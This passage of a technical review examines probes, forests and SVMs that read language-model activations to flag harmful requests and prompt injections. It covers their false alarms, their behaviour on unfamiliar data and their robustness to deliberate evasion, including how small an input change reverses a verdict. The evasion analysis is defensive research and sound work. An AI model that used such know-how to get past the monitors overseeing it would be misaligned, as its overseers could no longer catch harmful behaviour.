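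| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probe | 80% / 70% | 98% / 94% | 90% / 82% | 79% / 80% |
| Regularised logistic regression, same data | 59% / 39% | 95% / 81% | 81% / 58% | 91% / 69% |
| Regularised logistic regression, matched data | 17% / 6% | 11% / 10% | 33% / 15% | 95% / 82% |

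The false alarm rates use a threshold of 0.5. The last column uses a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal material in the training applications, and counts only attacks that fooled the agent. The second and third rows differ only in the training data. In familiar applications, changing the data cut false alarms on clean twins from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model, and on look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16%.

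The added examples reduced false alarms more when they matched the attacks. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes stopped the monitor from relying on the formatting shortcut, but it still flagged many twins.

The remedy only partly worked. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats for which the probe had seen no look-alikes, it flagged 49% of these notices in familiar applications. In new applications, at the 0.5 threshold, it caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, while the standard probe caught 95%. The standard probe also caught more successful attacks, 87% against 74%, if the operator could set a strict threshold using the new application's own traffic. Such a threshold is higher than most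 clean twins' scores, so the shortcut does less harm.

### Scores far from the training data

Matched negatives help with cases that the developer has thought of. In other cases, the monitor's score depends on how its learning algorithm generalizes beyond the training examples.

A tree can't extrapolate. Once a neuron has passed the last threshold that training placed on it, moving it further doesn't change the score. If a tree gives 0.95 whenever neuron 17 is above 0.3, it gives 0.95 at 0.4 and at 40. Forests and boosted trees add up such constants, so they behave the same way. Changes in neurons that a model doesn't test also have no effect on its score.

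An RBF SVM's score is a constant b plus the weighted similarities to the support vectors, so it approaches b as an activation gets farther from them. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent neurons, two ordinary activations had a similarity of about 0.135. An activation twice as far from the support vectors would have a similarity of about 0.0003 to each, leaving a score close to b. The SVM therefore flags all sufficiently distant activations if b is positive and passes them all if b is negative. A one-class SVM's score approaches −ρ instead, which always raises an alarm.

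Moving an activation a distance t along the direction of a linear probe's weights adds t‖w‖ to the score before the sigmoid, so the score keeps growing as the activation moves farther. If that score goes from 2 to 10, the probability goes from 0.88 to 0.99995, so the probe can assign its highest probability to an input unlike any it was trained on. Moving the activation at right angles to the weights doesn't change the score, however far it moves. An MLP probe also becomes linear far out along any line, though the slope there may depend on hidden units that few training examples tested. A nearest-neighbour monitor uses the votes of the closest stored examples even when none of them is close.

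None of these behaviours is safe in general, but they may matter less often than the geometry suggests. The typing errors that David and colleagues studied rotated activations but hardly changed their length. The most disruptive error rotated the probe's input vector by 26 degrees, which is less than the average angle of about 35 degrees between the vectors of two different prompts. A monitor can therefore fail even when the activation stays within the region that its training data covered.

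A system can also measure how far an input is from the training data and rely less on the probe when that distance is large. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, did this for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. As the Mahalanobis distance from the training data grew, their system gave more weight to the probability the model had assigned to its own answer. On short answers, this worked better than earlier ways of combining the two in almost every test on new data. It failed on long answers, where that probability predicted correctness no better than chance.

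### Do the data matter more than the learner?

Wang and colleagues' results partly support the view that developers should focus more on improving the training data than on choosing a classifier. They repeated the cleaned-prompt test with logistic regression and an MLP, and all three classifiers fell from 99% to between 23% and 30%. They infer that superficial patterns are inherent to probing, but they never trained on cleaned prompts. Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest a narrower conclusion, since a linear probe dropped most of its shortcuts once the data contradicted them.

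Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes and found that architecture made little difference on new data, except that linear probes were sometimes much less robust. Other design choices mattered more, including some that made almost no difference on familiar data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, probes that averaged over the answer's tokens scored 0.58 on familiar data, and probes that read only the last token scored 0.57. On a different task, their scores were 0.25 and 0.09. Probes on middle layers also transferred better than probes on the last layer. Lee and colleagues found that logistic regression and an MLP performed almost equally well on hallucinations, but this is therefore weak evidence about how the two compare under distribution shift.

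David and colleagues provide the best evidence against the view. They repeated Fomin's test with 29 datasets and five kinds of probe. The first AUROC column gives the average of the AUROCs computed separately on each of the seven datasets that contain both classes. The second gives the AUROC on those seven datasets pooled together, so it is also lowered when the same score means different things on different datasets.

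| Probe | AUROC within datasets | AUROC, pooled | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| MLP, average of all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MLP, highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

The attention probe and the linear probe differ by ten points in the first column, though seven datasets are too few for a firm ranking. The differences on single datasets were much larger, and each probe did better on some of them. The linear probe flagged 93% of one set of harmless tool requests, while the attention probe flagged 0.5%. On a set of tool-use attacks, the linear probe caught all the attacks and the attention probe caught 56%. All five probes flagged at least 97% of another set of harmless tool conversations. A developer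 can't know in advance which of these sets real traffic will resemble.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that good performance across new kinds of data requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiment, fitting the same type of linear classifier better raised the share of successful attacks caught in familiar applications from 79% to 91%, and the matched data added only four percentage points. But the data accounted for most of the reduction in false alarms. So the data probably matter more for harmless cases that resemble attacks, and the way a probe combines tokens matters more for long inputs.

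Classical learners differ from linear probes mainly in the shape of their decision boundaries, but few studies seem to compare a forest or an RBF SVM with a linear probe on shifted activations. Kantamneni and colleagues included XGBoost and nearest neighbours among their methods, but their test on translated and altered prompts compared only logistic regression with an SAE probe, and logistic regression usually did better. In Fomin's test on held-out datasets, logistic regression was 81.8% accurate, an MLP 80.1%, and a classifier based on the Mahalanobis distance to each class's average 76.0%. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), an MLP did best at grading essays from unseen collections, but the ranking of the language models changed irregularly from layer to layer.

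The closest test of how an SVM's kernel affects performance on unfamiliar data is AlignTree's evaluation on prompt injections, which were missing from its training data. RBF SVMs did far better than linear SVMs on one Qwen model but worse on a Gemma model. A developer who prefers a forest or an RBF SVM therefore has to test that choice on their own data.

### Testing on new data

Such a comparison needs test data from sources that contributed nothing to training. Fomin's method works for any learner that trains quickly. The results should show each source separately, at a threshold chosen beforehand, because an average can hide a source on which the monitor flags everything. Sources that contain both harmful and harmless cases are the most useful, since recognising the source isn't enough to determine the label. Stacey and colleagues recommend testing on both small shifts, such as a new dataset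 for the same task, and large ones, such as a different task.

The evaluation also needs matched negatives, which share everything with an attack except the danger. Each attack and its harmless twin must both be in the training set or both be in the test set. Kale and Vishwanath left out test attacks whose clean twin had appeared in training, because training on the twin would have given away part of the answer. They also kept one kind of look-alike, harmless instructions, out of training altogether, which helps to check whether the monitor has learned more than a list of exceptions.

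Finally, the developer should train baselines that see only surface features, such as position, length or word counts. If a baseline matches the monitor, the test can't establish that the monitor detects danger. A surface baseline that does well on one test can still fail on other data. Kale and Vishwanath trained a word-count filter on their matched data, and it distinguished attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as their probe did. But in new applications, with the threshold carried over from the old ones, the filter caught 38% of successful attacks and the probe caught 82%.

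## Robustness to deliberate evasion

A monitor can do well on unfamiliar data and still fail when someone chooses an input to keep its score low. Suppose it misses 1% of the ways to word a harmful request. In ordinary traffic it will miss about 1% of those requests, but an adversary who finds one of the missed wordings can use it every time. Some of Kramár and colleagues' probes failed without anyone searching for such a wording, because the prompts were much longer than the training examples.

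In thousands of dimensions, a random shift usually moves an activation much less towards the boundary than a shift of the same length aimed straight at it. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent neurons, the centre of the harmful class lies 1 standard deviation from the best linear boundary. A shift of length 1 aimed straight at the boundary reaches it from that centre, but a random shift of length 10 typically moves an activation only about 10/√4,096, or 0.16, towards or away from it. Adding random noise to activations is therefore a poor test of security.

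An adversary also affects only the share of harmful requests that the monitor misses. A threshold set on harmless data still limits false alarms, because the adversary doesn't alter other people's harmless requests, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of harmful ones.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Defenders can measure how small a change would reverse a monitor's verdict. For a linear probe, the shortest distance from an activation to the boundary is

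distance = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

With weights (3, 4) and b = −5, the activation (3, 1) has a score of 8. The weight vector has length 5, so the activation's distance from the decision boundary is 8/5, or 1.6. Research on trees usually measures distance by the largest change to any single input. For a linear probe, this distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 8/7, or about 1.14. The two measures differ more as neurons are added. A straight-line distance of 1, spread evenly over 4,096 neurons, changes each neuron by about 0.016.

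*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats each leaf of a decision tree as a box and calculates how far the input lies outside it. Suppose a tree raises an alarm when neuron 17 is above 0.3 and neuron 40 is at most 1.2, and their current values are 0.8 and 1.0. Raising neuron 40 by just over 0.2 would then stop the alarm.

| Neuron 17 | Neuron 40 | Verdict | Change needed to reach this leaf |
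|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.3 | any value | no alarm | 0.5 on neuron 17 |
| above 0.3 | at most 1.2 | alarm | none |
| above 0.3 | above 1.2 | no alarm | just over 0.2 on neuron 40 |

The nearest leaf with the other verdict is the last one, so the distance is 0.2. If both neurons have to change, the distance is the larger of the two changes. For example, if neuron 17 is at 0.1 and neuron 40 is at 1.6, they have to change by 0.2 and 0.4 to reach the alarm leaf, so the distance is 0.4. The calculation visits each node at most once, so it is practical to run for every alarm.

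An RBF SVM has no such formula, but a defender can prove a minimum distance. The kernel's slope is never steeper than √(2γ/e), so the distance is at least

|score| / (Σα_i × √(2γ/e))

If γ = 1/4096 and the support-vector weights add up to 100, an activation with a score of 1 is at least 0.75 away from the decision boundary. A larger γ shortens this guaranteed distance.

A verdict that takes a large change to reverse is of little use if it is wrong. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* that a monitor that never raises an alarm is perfectly stable, so they count a case as robust only if the verdict is correct and no permitted change can reverse it.

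### Proofs for forests and boosted trees

The distance for a forest can't be calculated from the distances for its single trees alone. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that test the same input at thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. The input is 11 and can change by at most 2. Lowering it can reverse only the first tree and raising it can reverse only the second, so at most one vote changes and the majority stays the same.

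*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that finding the smallest input change that flips a tree ensemble's classification is NP-hard in general, but also gave a method for solving particular cases exactly. The method assigns a yes-or-no variable to each test and a variable to each leaf for whether the input reaches it. Constraints keep the tests consistent (a value below 1 is also below 2) and select one leaf per tree. A general-purpose solver then searches for the smallest change. It found the exact size of that change for 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and for a forest of 80 trees up to 22 tests deep, both with 784 inputs.

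Exact answers can take a long time to compute, so later verifiers also offer bounds. The method from Chen and colleagues divides the trees into small groups, finds which leaves within each group an input could reach together, and adds up the worst result from each group. There may be no single input that produces all of these worst results, so the method can underestimate the true distance but never overestimate it. The table shows averages per example for ordinary boosted trees, with inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1.

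| Dataset | Exact distance | Solver time | Guaranteed distance | Time for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| MNIST digits | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.1 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents a program that computes an upper and a lower bound, which get closer the longer it runs. On digits, with 50 trees of depth 5 per class, it proved its answer exact in 99% of cases. With ensembles of up to 500 trees, 30 seconds was often too short for an exact answer but still gave usable bounds. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) found that verification time rises steeply with both the number of trees and their depth.

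Some forests used as monitors are small enough for these tools. For AlignTree's 50 shallow trees, a solver could probably determine whether changing the input scores by at most 0.05 each could cancel a given alarm. A forest that takes thousands of raw neurons as input would be harder to check, although the number and depth of its trees probably matter more than the number of input neurons.

A developer can also design the forest to be easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues require thresholds on the same input in different trees to be more than twice the permitted change apart. In their example, which permits changes of up to 2, thresholds of 12 and 17 are far enough apart, but 10 and 12 are not. A permitted change to an input can then cross that input's thresholds in at most one tree, which removes the conflict that made the general problem hard. Verification takes seconds, but the forest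 loses some accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the approach to boosted trees. The restriction might suit activations, because trees with thousands of neurons to choose from seldom need to share one.

### Training trees to withstand small changes

Ordinary decision tree training places a threshold wherever it best separates the examples, even if many of them lie close to it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, instead choose the split that performs best in its worst case. An adversary could move any example within ε of the threshold to either side, so they score each split by the arrangement of those examples that makes it least useful. In their illustration with ten points, the ordinary split is 80% accurate, but small changes can reduce that to zero. Another split stays at least 70% accurate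 under any changes within the same limit.

Checking every arrangement would take too long, so the method for boosted trees checks only four: no movement, all nearby examples on the left, all on the right, and all on the side opposite where they started. The distances below are exact averages from Kantchelian's solver, again with inputs between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Trees | Distance, ordinary → robust | Accuracy, ordinary → robust |
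|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.201 → 0.406 | 96.4% → 97.8% |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.047 → 0.114 | 77.3% → 78.6% |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.031 → 0.037 | 98.0% → 95.9% |
| cod-rna | 80 | 0.034 → 0.054 | 96.5% → 88.0% |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 0.064 → 0.315 | 99.8% → 99.7% |

Robustness on the digits improved almost fivefold with hardly any loss of accuracy, while on cod-rna it improved modestly and accuracy fell by more than eight points. A developer can't assume that activations will behave like the digits, where many pixels are nearly black or nearly white and a threshold can sit safely in between. SAE features that are either clearly active or at zero might be similar, but raw neurons probably aren't, because their values are spread continuously around the threshold.

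Robust training protects only against the kind of change used in training. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on images with up to 28 altered pixels. These trees were the most robust of all the models in the study by the number of pixels an adversary would have to change, but they were less robust than the original boosted trees by the other three measures (total change, straight-line distance and largest change to one pixel).

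### Are trees safer without gradients?

A tree's lack of useful gradients doesn't make it robust to evasion. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input most affects the output, which helps an attacker find the decision boundary. Neural probes have useful gradients and trees don't, because a tree's score stays constant until the input crosses a threshold. But the lack of a gradient doesn't move the boundary further away, and the exact solver doesn't need gradients. Chen and colleagues reject the idea that trees are safer for this reason, since they found that small changes could mislead ordinary boosted trees on all eleven of their datasets. The practical danger is that a defender tests a forest only with gradient-based tools and concludes that it is secure because those tools fail.

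There is better evidence for the opposite claim, that trees are more brittle because their scores jump at thresholds. Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models at telling handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 images that all seven classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to mislead by all four measures of change. The linear models took larger changes to mislead, even though they were wrong on 1.5% of the test images, compared with at most 0.25% for the tree models. This comparison is reliable because a solver found the smallest misleading change for both kinds of model. The RBF SVM seemed the most robust, but for the SVM and the neural network they could report only the smallest change they had found, and smaller ones may exist.

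Among the linear models, logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights was clearly more brittle than the version with a penalty on their squares, because it put large weights on a few pixels. The penalty that helps a linear probe find a few relevant neurons may therefore also make the probe easier to evade.

The example with 4,096 neurons suggests that a forest could be brittle on activations, depending on how the size of a shift is measured. In the forest with one single-test tree per neuron, a typical harmful activation gets only about 26 votes more than half, and about 26 neurons on the harmful side lie within 0.016 of their thresholds. A combined shift with a straight-line length of about 0.05 is enough to reverse those neurons' votes, while evading the linear probe takes a length of 1. If the shift is measured by the largest change to any single neuron, the two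 monitors are equally robust, at about 0.016.

A tree ensemble's score can also fall and then recover as one input steadily increases. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched boosted trees for glitches, places where a slight, steady increase in one input reverses the verdict and then restores it, and found them in almost every model they examined. In a breast cancer model, the predicted risk fell sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased, which three oncologists confirmed was an error. Linear probes can't have glitches, because each weight has a fixed sign, and neither can boosted trees constrained so that a higher input never lowers the score.

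But brittleness varies widely between datasets. Gerlach and colleagues allowed small changes to the inputs and counted how many cases were still classified correctly.

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Forest after changes | Robust forest (Groot) after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 92% | 83% | 92% |
| Malware | 58% | 41% | 58% |
| Payment fraud | 77% | 10% | 76% |

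The fraud result is surprising because Gerlach and colleagues had chosen the size of the changes so that they would reverse only about 10% of a forest's correct classifications. The forest in the table had been tuned separately, so its settings may explain the difference. If they do, two forests with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, and a developer has to measure the robustness of the forest that will be deployed.

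### Pattern monitors that tolerate bounded changes

The on/off pattern monitors described earlier can also raise a false alarm when a slight change in lighting switches a neuron. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, fixes this while building the monitor. For each training image, the method assumes every input, or every neuron in some earlier layer, could change by up to Δ, and calculates the range of values each monitored neuron could then take. The monitor stores "on" if the whole range is above the cut-off and "off" if the whole range is at or below it. If the range crosses the cut-off, the monitor accepts either state.

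An alarm then proves that no training image lies within Δ of the new one. Cheng tested the monitor on a network that steered a vehicle around a laboratory track. The false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before.

This is a guarantee against false alarms, so it doesn't help against evasion. The method enlarges the region of normal patterns, which can only reduce the number of alarms. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few alarms of any kind. A security guarantee would require a proof that every input close to a known attack still raises an alarm.

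### From activations to text

All these guarantees assume a limit on how far the monitor's inputs can move. An adversary who uses a language model chooses text, which the network turns into activations, and nothing limits the resulting change to 0.016 per neuron. In the earlier typing-error tests, the worst error rotated the activation vector by 26 degrees, which amounts to moving it by about 45% of its length, even though nobody had chosen that error to fool the probe. For a vector of 4,096 independent neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1, that is a distance of about 29, while the linear boundary is only 1 away.

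The guarantee can also be too pessimistic. Text is discrete, and many nearby activations may correspond to no prompt, or only to prompts that are no longer harmful. A short distance to the boundary means the monitor might be easy to evade, but it doesn't prove that any text can evade it.

To close the gap, a defender would need a proof that covers every permitted rewording. If the set of rewordings is limited, the defender could in principle test each one. But if ten words in a prompt each have five acceptable options, counting the original, the language model has to process about 9.8 million versions. Nobody can list every way to rephrase a whole request. Proofs about the monitored network have a similar limit, because they also cover only a stated region of inputs.

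Defenders therefore have to rely on tests, which are informative only if the adversary knows about the monitor. Detectors with high scores on fixed tests have lost much of their accuracy against informed adversaries. In one study that Aldahdooh and colleagues review, such adversaries defeated all ten image detectors. The strong results described earlier for NIC and AlignTree came from attacks on the monitored network, not the monitor, so they don't show how well either monitor would detect an attacker trying to evade it.

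### Activation monitors and text classifiers

Some evidence favours activation monitors. In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* compared simple probes with text classifiers and found the probes more robust to adversarial pressure at every level of access the adversaries had. The two performed about equally well on ordinary data. In a 2025 post, Anthropic also reported that probes could outperform its baselines on attacks, but the attackers had not adapted to the probes.

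These results support reading activations, but they don't favour one learner over another. Kantchelian's comparison included trees, an SVM, linear models and a neural network, but on pixels rather than activations. A limited search found no study that tested trees, SVMs and neural probes against equally strong attacks on the same activations, though one may exist. Such a study would have to let the adversary adapt to each monitor separately, because reusing attacks designed for a linear probe would make a random forest look more robust than it is.

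*Activation Monitoring* also found that the probes' errors were uncorrelated with the text classifiers' errors. Suppose a probe and a text classifier each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent and either one can flag a request, together they miss 1% of attacks and flag about 2% of harmless requests. Constitutional Classifiers++ also benefits from having two stages that make different errors.

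The 1% figure holds only for attacks not aimed at both monitors. An adversary who knows about both will look for inputs that both miss, so errors that were independent on a fixed test may coincide. A defender should therefore test the monitors together against attackers who know about both, and measure how often an attack gets past the whole system.
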